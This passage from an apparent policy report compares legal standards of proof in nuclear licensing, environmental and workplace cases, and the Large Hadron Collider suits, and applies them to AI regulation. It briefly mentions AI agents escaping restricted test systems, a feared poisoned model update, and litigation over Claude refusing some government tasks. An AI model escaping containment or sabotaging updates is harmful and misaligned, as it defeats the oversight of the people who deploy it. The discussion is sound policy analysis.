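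An AI regulator that copied this rule could have the same problem. Suppose a researcher finds a way around the safeguards of every chatbot on the market. Because her objection would not be specific to any one chatbot, the regulator could keep approving new ones while it studied the general issue. Thayer's view of presumptions would avoid this, because the researcher's evidence would end the presumption even though every chatbot shared the flaw.

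### A risk estimate and an accident

For its first twenty years, the AEC had no good way to calculate the chance of a serious accident. Its successor published the first full attempt, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. The researchers listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. They calculated the chance of each failure, partly from records of how often pumps and valves break, and combined the results to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

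In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

American power reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%. If the true rate was one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance was about 33%, almost 17 times as high. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it was a good reason to distrust the study's lower figure. The study had done better at finding weak points. It had identified small leaks and human error as more important than the huge pipe breaks that safety reviews had concentrated on.

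It is harder to say whether the Three Mile Island accident disproved the NRC's finding of reasonable assurance, made when it licensed the reactor about a year earlier. The containment did protect the public. But the evidence behind the finding was incomplete in a way the NRC could have corrected. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed in time, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island.

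The NRC responded by keeping the "reasonable assurance" standard but requiring more to meet it. For example, it began to require reasonable assurance that emergency plans would work. Judge Ginsburg explained in a 1985 opinion that the agency must find that protective measures "can and will be taken" before it licenses a plant.

### How safe is safe enough?

Two official inquiries into Three Mile Island told the NRC to explain how safe it wanted plants to be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts how the agency arrived at its answer. The Advisory Committee proposed a trial version in 1980, and the Commission adopted final goals in 1986. Two apply to people who live nearby, and two further benchmarks apply to the plant itself:

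| Risk | Goal or benchmark |
|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within a mile | No more than 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for people within 10 miles | No more than 0.1% of the risk of death from cancer with other causes |
| Severe damage to the core | Less than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation |
| Large release of radioactive material | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year of operation |

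If about 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, the first goal allows a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. The core damage benchmark would allow a 33% chance of at least one severely damaged core in a country with 100 reactors that each run for 40 years. The NRC can accept this because it also relies on containment to keep most such accidents from hurting anyone.

The benchmarks weren't entirely consistent. If a core melts once in 10,000 years and containment fails in one melt out of ten, a large release happens once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the last row allows. The NRC's staff tried for years to define a "large release" but found that any definition would make the one-in-a-million figure far stricter than the health goals required, and the agency gave up the effort in 1993.

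A plant doesn't have to meet the safety goals to get a licence. The Commission said in 1990 that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and that adequate protection was a case-by-case finding based on its regulations. The Advisory Committee had suggested a better use for the goals, checking whether the regulations were strict enough. If plants that followed the rules were, as a group, riskier than the goals allowed, the NRC should change the rules. That way, a licence doesn't depend on an uncertain estimate for one plant, but the public still has a figure against which to judge the regulator.

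### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

Congress and the White House have been pushing the NRC to license reactors faster. A 2019 law required it to write rules suitable for many reactor designs. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to work more efficiently and to change its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An executive order in May 2025 required a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* gives the deadlines as nine months for proposed rules and 18 months for final ones.

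The NRC approved Part 53, an optional new framework for reactor designs, in March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a count of only two plants approved under the previous framework since 1989. According to Campbell's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), Part 53 makes risk calculations central to decisions that the older rules mostly settled with detailed requirements, and applicants propose their own risk measures. Part 53 also leaves out a proposed duty to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable".

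In its earlier proposal for Part 53, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the NRC said it aimed for a level of safety equivalent to that of existing plants. Whether the new route achieves this will depend more than before on how well NRC staff can check an applicant's calculations.

Two more final rules followed in October 2026. One lets companies reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Department of Energy and the military, and the other sets deadlines for contested hearings. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports limits of 18, 12 or six months, depending on complexity, and says hearings will no longer wait for the staff to finish their technical review. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) adds that the hearing rule applies to cases announced from 3 December, and that the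 NRC dropped a plan to make opponents argue the merits of an objection before it would admit the objection to a hearing.

The largest part of the overhaul is unfinished. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal from July with 17 sets of changes, covering topics from siting to emergency planning. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the Commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, which is after the executive order's 23 November deadline.

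The NRC says that none of this lowers its safety standards, and the Act still requires adequate protection, but the agency's ability to check for it may be weakening. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that in November the agency also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee. If fewer experts check an application in less time, the burden and standard of proof stay the same, but the finding may have less evidential weight behind it.

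Supporters of the overhaul reply that the old process was slow and expensive, and Nieh wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism". Some evidence supports them. In 1990 the Commission noted that the plants it had studied did better than the health goals required, and acknowledged that its rules might be too strict.

### What would the phrase mean for AI?

Early drafts of California's SB 1047 applied the phrase "reasonable assurance" to AI models, but in nuclear licensing the phrase got most of its meaning from things that AI doesn't yet have. The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1956 that reactor safety depended on recognising every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radiation, making those accidents improbable, and using containment and distance to protect the public if one happened.

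Engineers could make a reasonable attempt at the first task because a reactor's fuel, coolant and pipes follow well-understood physics. Nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose model because users keep finding new uses for it.

Nuclear risk calculations could use failure records for valves and pumps, but an AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates. Many of the worst outcomes also involve people who deliberately misuse the model. The nuclear safety goals left out sabotage because the NRC had no basis for measuring its risk, so even the best nuclear calculations don't show how to estimate the risk of misuse.

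Containment is the most serious gap. At Three Mile Island, the operators, the valve and the cooling all failed, but a concrete building still protected the public. AI developers test agents inside restricted computer systems, but the Hugging Face attack showed that agents can escape them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer contain the model.

Proof that a developer had followed a design rule would also mean little if nobody knew how much safety margin the rule left. In the steel wall example, a 20 mm rule gave great certainty because engineers knew that the wall would hold at 15 mm. Suppose an AI rule lets a developer release a model that succeeds on fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Nobody knows whether real attacks become practical at 60% or at 10%, so a model that scored 15% might have a huge safety margin or none.

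The vagueness of "reasonable assurance" let nuclear regulators license unfamiliar designs and tighten the rules after an accident without asking Congress for a new law. But it also lets them loosen the rules without a new law, and outsiders can't tell from the phrase whether they have gone too far. The safety goals are more useful for that, since anyone can ask whether plants licensed under the looser rules will still keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year.

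For AI, the vagueness of "reasonable assurance" would be mainly a defect until a regulator had written detailed rules, because reviewers could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the regulator to publish what evidence it will accept, what margin it wants and why it grants each approval. The Advisory Committee's 1980 proposal also offers a useful format. It set two numbers for each risk, a limit that no plant could exceed and a lower goal. If a plant's risk fell between the two, the company would have to make any improvement that was worth its cost.

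Current AI tests involve far too few trials to support probabilities as small as those used in nuclear licensing. A finding of reasonable assurance about a frontier model would therefore rest mostly on what McCullough called competent judgment. The AEC knew how little it could prove in those years, so it also required containment, favoured remote sites and made the Lake Erie reactor start at low power. An AI regulator in the same position could initially limit access to a small group of vetted users and require that the developer be able to switch the model off.

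## How do courts review a regulator's finding of risk?

A company can usually go to court if a regulator restricts its product, and so can people who think the regulator was too lenient. The court applies a standard of review, which limits how closely it may examine the regulator's decision, rather than deciding for itself how dangerous the product is.

American federal courts mainly use two standards to review a regulator's finding of risk. Under the "substantial evidence" standard, the court upholds a finding if a reasonable person could have reached it on the whole record. This is less demanding than a preponderance of the evidence, so judges may have to uphold a finding they think is probably wrong. Under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, the court examines the agency's reasoning. The usual test comes from *State Farm* (1983). An agency fails it by relying on factors Congress didn't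 intend it to consider, ignoring an important part of the problem, contradicting its own evidence, or reaching a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of expert opinion. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety rule because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags instead. When the dispute is about whether the facts support a decision, the two standards are nearly the same in practice.

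Suppose an agency must hold back any AI model with more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and reasonable experts' estimates for one model range from 0.2% to 4%. A court would probably uphold the agency's decision whether it blocked or cleared the model. Judges defer because Congress gave the decision to the agency, and because few judges could assess the science better than the agency.

### Fibres in the water and lead in petrol

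In the early 1970s, the Reserve Mining Company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior. Fibres resembling asbestos turned up in the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Workers who breathed asbestos dust had high rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking the fibres was harmful, and a study of tissue from dead Duluth residents didn't find that the fibres had built up in their bodies. The government sued under a law against water pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons".

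In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a federal appeals court said it couldn't find that harm was more likely than not. But it read the statute's word "endangering" as precautionary, so a "reasonable medical concern" was enough to require the company to stop discharging waste into Lake Superior. Because the danger was uncertain and closing the plant would have eliminated more than 3,000 jobs, the court gave the company time to move its waste disposal onto land. The judges weighed the evidence themselves rather than reviewing an agency's finding.

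*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) concerned an agency's finding under the Clean Air Act, which let the EPA control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. It had evidence that many city children had too much lead in their blood, and that lead from exhausts settled in dust that children swallow. But children also took in lead from paint and food, and no study showed that petrol alone had poisoned anyone.

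The D.C. Circuit upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines "probability and severity", so a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a smaller one. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 20 deaths both come to ten expected deaths. He would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is precautionary and the science is unsettled. The EPA could rely on several suggestive studies even if none was conclusive.

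Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, thought that inconclusive studies were still inconclusive when taken together. That is a fair objection if the studies all share the same flaw, but it is wrong if they are independent, because several weak studies can then add up to strong evidence.

The judges who upheld the order disagreed about their role. David Bazelon thought judges without technical training should only check that the agency had listened to its critics and explained its decision. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to review these decisions, so judges had to learn enough science to do it.

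Later evidence supported the EPA. Americans' average blood lead level fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol. In 1977 Congress endorsed the precautionary reading by changing the Clean Air Act's wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

### Benzene and the "significant risk"

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence came mostly from workers exposed to far more than 10 parts per million. OSHA said it couldn't estimate the risk at lower levels. It assumed no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and set the lowest limit it thought industry could meet.

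The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. The statute authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that "safe" doesn't mean free of all risk. OSHA therefore first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a "significant risk". Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

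These examples are hard to compare because the first is the risk of a single drink and the second is the risk of repeated exposure. If 300 million people drank two glasses of that water a day, about 219 of them would die of it each year. A law that required a "significant risk" from an AI model would have the same problem, so it would have to specify whether the risk is measured per conversation, per user or per year. At a billion conversations a day, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per conversation means about one disaster a day.

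Stevens said the test was no "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that the statute required OSHA to use the "best available evidence". He thought the plurality had left workers unprotected against risks that nobody could yet measure.

### Who loses when the science is unsettled?

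In *Ethyl*, the court let the agency act even though the science was unsettled, so the companies challenging its rule lost. In the benzene case, the court ruled against the agency, and workers remained at risk until the agency issued a new rule.

The statutes explain part of the difference. The EPA's was about danger, while OSHA's was about making workplaces safe and required substantial evidence. But the close votes suggest that neither text determined the outcome. The EPA had also tried to show that lead posed a significant risk, whereas OSHA had relied on a general assumption about carcinogens. OSHA might have won if it had produced a rough estimate from the high-exposure data.

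The two tests can still give different answers on the same evidence. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 40% chance that a chemical kills 1 exposed worker in 100, and a 60% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is 1 in 250, four times Stevens's figure of one in a thousand. Under *Ethyl*, the agency could act. The benzene test, read literally, requires the agency to show that a significant risk is more likely than not, and the agency loses because the risk is only 40% likely. The agency could reply that, given what anyone knows, the risk is 1 in 250, and this seems the better view. Evidence about AI models is often like this, because reviewers may be unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability at all.

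An agency with good data can meet the benzene test easily. OSHA had also set limits on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. Its data showed that 25% of workers would have at least mild symptoms at a dust level of 500 micrograms per cubic metre, and about 13% at 200. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court accepted that this was a significant risk. The Court rejected the industry's argument that OSHA also had to show that the benefits were worth the cost, because the statute required OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and feasible means capable of being done.

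Critics of the benzene decision say requiring numbers delays protection. OSHA didn't bring back the limit of 1 part per million until 1987, when it estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at the new one. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan calculated in 1989 that exposures above the new limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. In 1989 OSHA tried to go faster by setting limits for 428 substances at once, but an appeals court threw them all out in 1992 because the agency hadn't shown a significant risk for each one. The Government Accountability Office later found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

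Calculating risks takes up only part of the time OSHA needs to set a standard, since it must also hold hearings and show that the standard is feasible. Defenders of the benzene decision add that without some threshold of risk, an agency could impose huge costs to remove a trivial danger. Critics of *Ethyl* similarly argue that judges who accept suggestive evidence may accept almost anything an agency says. The case of lead shows why waiting for certainty can be a mistake, but it doesn't prove that regulators should act on every suspicion.

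### Deference to a finding of no risk

Deference can also protect an agency that plays down a risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once buried permanently, would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody had built a permanent repository to test this, and the United States still has none for waste from commercial reactors. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption, mainly because the agency had admitted the uncertainty and deliberately overestimated other releases. The Court said that when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

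An AI regulator that cleared a model on weak evidence could rely on the same words if it disclosed what it didn't know. People who worry about wrongful clearance therefore can't count on courts to correct it, and would need a law that puts the burden of persuasion on the developer when the agency makes its decision.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

For forty years, courts also deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still defer to agencies on facts and policy. In a case like *Ethyl*, the court would decide what "endanger" means, then defer to the EPA on whether lead does so. Congress can still give an agency discretion by using a word like "appropriate" in the statute.

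In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court strengthened courts' deference to agencies on questions of fact. An appeals court had rejected a 3,600-page environmental review of a railway in Utah because it didn't fully examine the oil drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, and told judges to accept an agency's choices within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The law in the case requires agencies only to study environmental effects, so lower courts may defer less when they review decisions about safety.

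In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants and told the EPA to decide, based on the science, whether they endanger the public. The EPA found in 2009 that they do. The D.C. Circuit upheld this endangerment finding in 2012, relying on *Ethyl*, and didn't require the EPA to set a numerical threshold of danger.

On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act doesn't allow vehicle standards meant to address global climate change, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Health and environmental groups sued within a week, and 24 states followed in March. The groups say the evidence of harm has only grown stronger since 2009, according to The Independent's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal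 of rule*. The court may decide the case on the legal question without reviewing that evidence. The EPA cites *Loper Bright*, but under that ruling the judges owe no deference to the EPA's new reading of the Act.

The EPA also argued that regulating vehicle emissions would be futile, a factual claim that courts would normally defer to. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post hostile to the challengers, quotes their complaint that the EPA replaced the analysis behind this claim after the public had commented on the earlier version. Even a deferential court can object to that, because the public had no chance to point out errors in the new analysis. Watts Up With That?, another blog critical of climate regulation, reported in mid-August that the court still hadn't set a schedule for the main written arguments (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*,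 2026).

### Two courts and one AI company

Two federal courts have reviewed a government finding that an AI company, Anthropic, posed a risk. Anthropic's contracts barred the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

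The department relied on two statutes with similar but not identical wording, and each led to a different court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
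| Result | Anthropic won in California in August | The government won in the D.C. Circuit in September |

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might covertly sabotage its own models. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. By the end of the case, neither side disputed that the company can't access or alter a model once the department has deployed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future update. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do that, and that only its questions and public criticism were unique to Anthropic. Even with "maximum deference", she found no "articulable basis" for suspecting sabotage.

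Lin also found the decision arbitrary and capricious. The statute required the department to determine that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record stated that conclusion without any supporting analysis. The department could, for example, have stopped buying Claude. The memo was written one business day after Hegseth announced the result, and two days later Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a vital system.

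The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" as covering any supplier that shapes what its product will do, whatever its motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. It cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign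 sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

The statutes' wording explains much of the disagreement, since one court needed a reason to suspect malice and the other needed only a reason to doubt that Claude would do what the military wanted. The wording doesn't explain all of it, because both statutes required a finding about less intrusive measures and only the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's finding.

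Neither decision relied on a numerical probability of harm. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, a judge who later joined the majority called the model "a fundamental black box". If unpredictability alone justified exclusion, the government could exclude any frontier model. It had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

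The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not last. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

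Both decisions are imperfect guides to AI safety regulation. The government was acting as a military buyer, which usually gets more deference than a regulator, and it complained that Claude had too many restrictions.

### Choosing the words of an AI law

Suppose Congress let an agency block AI models, and the agency's main evidence was the earlier forty-volunteer trial on biological weapons, which was inconclusive. The result in court would depend heavily on the statute:

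| The agency may block a model if | Based on | Is the trial enough? |
|---|---|---|
| it "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public | Clean Air Act since 1977 | Possibly, if the agency explains how severe an attack could be and cites other suggestive evidence |
| it more likely than not poses a significant risk | Benzene decision | Probably not, without at least a rough estimate of how much the model raises the chance of an attack |
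| no less burdensome measure would be adequate | The 1976 chemicals law, as applied to asbestos | No, until the agency has also ruled out filters, monitoring and restricted access |

The first wording suits a new technology better, because early evidence about a dangerous ability will rarely support a precise estimate. But an agency could use it against almost any model. Congress could limit this by requiring the agency to publish its reasoning and reconsider the order within a fixed time. Since *Loper Bright*, it would also help if Congress specified that the agency decides how much danger is too much, because judges might otherwise set that threshold themselves.

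Congress should also decide whether an agency's order stays in effect while a court reviews it. In Anthropic's case, the California judge suspended the government's actions in March. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). If a court suspended an order barring a developer from publishing a model's weights, the developer could publish them the same day, and the agency couldn't undo that by winning later.

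## How have courts treated catastrophes that have never happened?

Lead and benzene had made people ill before regulators restricted them, so judges had past victims to consider. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) warned of a disaster that had never happened. The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which CERN, the European physics laboratory, collides protons at nearly the speed of light. In 2008 several people asked courts in America and Europe to stop the collider, which they feared could destroy the Earth.

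### Black holes, strangelets and cosmic rays

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, who sued in Hawaii, described three ways this could happen:

- A collision creates a microscopic black hole, which swallows the planet.
- A collision creates a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of "strange matter", which converts ordinary matter into more of itself.
- A collision creates a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, which starts another runaway reaction.

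Physicists had considered strangelets before the previous large collider, RHIC, opened in New York. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued that positively charged strangelets would be harmless, and that cosmic rays (fast particles from space) had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) made the same kind of argument. Some cosmic rays collide with the atmosphere at higher energies than the LHC can reach, and the report estimated that such collisions on Earth already amount to about 100,000 LHC programmes. By the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials, this alone gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance that one programme destroys the planet. That isn't very reassuring, but cosmic rays also hit the Sun and every other star, which adds a vast number of trials.

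One objection is that natural collisions differ from artificial ones. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. CERN's physicists expected any black hole to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this. They also argued that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast black holes, and these stars have survived.

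Another objection is that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The survival of other stars mostly answers this objection, but not for a "vacuum bubble", a change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy any observers too.

### Which courts looked at the science?

Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al.* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the federal court in Hawaii ruled that the LHC wasn't a major federal action, because the United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote at CERN. She therefore had no power to decide the case and dismissed it. She said Congress didn't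 pass the Act to let scientists have this debate in federal court.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed on a different ground in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must show an actual or threatened injury, a link between it and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a court order would help. The judges called Wagner's fear speculative. They added that the US government didn't control the LHC and that CERN wasn't a party to the case, so a ruling for Wagner would have changed nothing.

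A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted her government to press for lower collision energies. She said the planet might have less than five years left. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), rejected her complaint, but the rules it set out were far more favourable to such claims than the American ones. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, current science must practically rule that harm out.

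The critic lost because she hadn't explained coherently how the disaster would happen. Some of her supporting ideas were unpublished and barely worked out, and she argued that the state had to disprove her warning. The court replied that a critic must first engage with the evidence against her own theory, however terrible the harm she predicts. Otherwise anyone could block any experiment by inventing a disaster to fit it. In effect, the court gave the critic a burden of production. If she had met it, the state would have had to take precautions, or withdraw from the project if it was taking part.

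The Constitutional Court left the choice between scientific theories to the government. A lower German court in Münster came closer to judging the science in 2012, when it found no reason to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). The European Court of Human Rights had refused to block the LHC's launch in 2008, though Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the court had not yet decided whether the collider violated the right to life. None of these courts held a trial at which physicists from both sides testified.

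### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert's tiny estimate of risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

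P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument promises a risk of 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The second term is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the argument promised. With other invented figures, the result changes as follows:

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
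|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

The second row closely resembles a real estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. An estimate that small is barely more reassuring than 1 in a billion unless the argument behind it is also less likely to be flawed.

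Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

The third column is the weak point in this method, because nobody knows how dangerous the LHC would be if CERN's argument failed. A critic could enter 1 in 10 and make almost any experiment look reckless. But a flawed safety argument doesn't make an experiment dangerous, and there may be other reasons to think it safe. A second argument that relies on different assumptions is therefore more useful than a lower risk estimate from the first, provided that the same error wouldn't invalidate both.

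The formula applies directly to a safety case for an AI model. If the risk stated in the case is 1 in 10 million, but the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the case is unsound and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, her overall estimate should be about 1 in 20,000.

### Judging the experts

The law professor Eric Johnson wrote *The Black Hole Case* (2009) partly because no court seemed likely to decide the question. He thought a judge who can't check the physics can still examine how likely the physicists are to be wrong. She can ask whether their theory might be defective, whether they worked carelessly, whether they believed one another too readily, and whether they had a reason to want a particular answer.

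CERN would have faced awkward questions, because four of the five people who wrote its 2008 safety report worked there and because the safety argument had changed. In 1999 physicists thought no collider could make a black hole. By 2001 some predicted that the LHC might make one every second, and the safety argument became that black holes would evaporate. The argument from dense stars came later.

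These facts justify closer scrutiny but are weak evidence about whether the LHC was dangerous. It is normally a good sign when an argument improves under criticism, and most people who understand collider physics have some connection to colliders. Johnson's questions seem most useful to a judge deciding whether to appoint independent experts.

### A bomb, some bacteria and plutonium in space

American courts had dealt with unprecedented dangers before the LHC. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission planned to explode a five-megaton bomb under Amchitka, an Alaskan island in an earthquake zone. Opponents feared a tsunami and a radioactive leak. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency's environmental statement had to include responsible opposing views, but it refused to stop the test after the government claimed that delay would harm national security. The Supreme Court also refused, by four votes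 to three, hours before the explosion, which caused no tsunami.

The opponents did better in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The National Institutes of Health had approved an experiment in which researchers would spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to reduce frost damage. The D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking the experiment because the agency had barely considered whether the bacteria would spread, a danger it had identified in the 1970s. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove that the bacteria would do harm. After further review, researchers sprayed the potatoes in 1987, with no known damage.

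Protesters sued to stop NASA from launching the Galileo probe in 1989 and the Cassini probe in 1997, both of which carried plutonium, and lost both times. NASA had studied the possible accidents and, for example, put the chance of Cassini hitting the Earth during a later flyby at less than one in a million. The judges declined to replace NASA's estimates with the critics'. Under environmental law, then, courts will usually accept an agency's conclusion that a risk is small if the agency has studied it, and are most likely to rule against an agency that ignored the danger.

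Agencies may leave out effects that are "remote and speculative". A remote effect is unlikely, while a speculative one has little evidence behind it. A plutonium accident was remote but not very speculative, because engineers had records of failed launches and a satellite had scattered plutonium in the atmosphere in 1964. From 1986, a White House regulation required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported them. The White House withdrew it in 2025, along with its other rules under the Act.

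### Standing and injunctions

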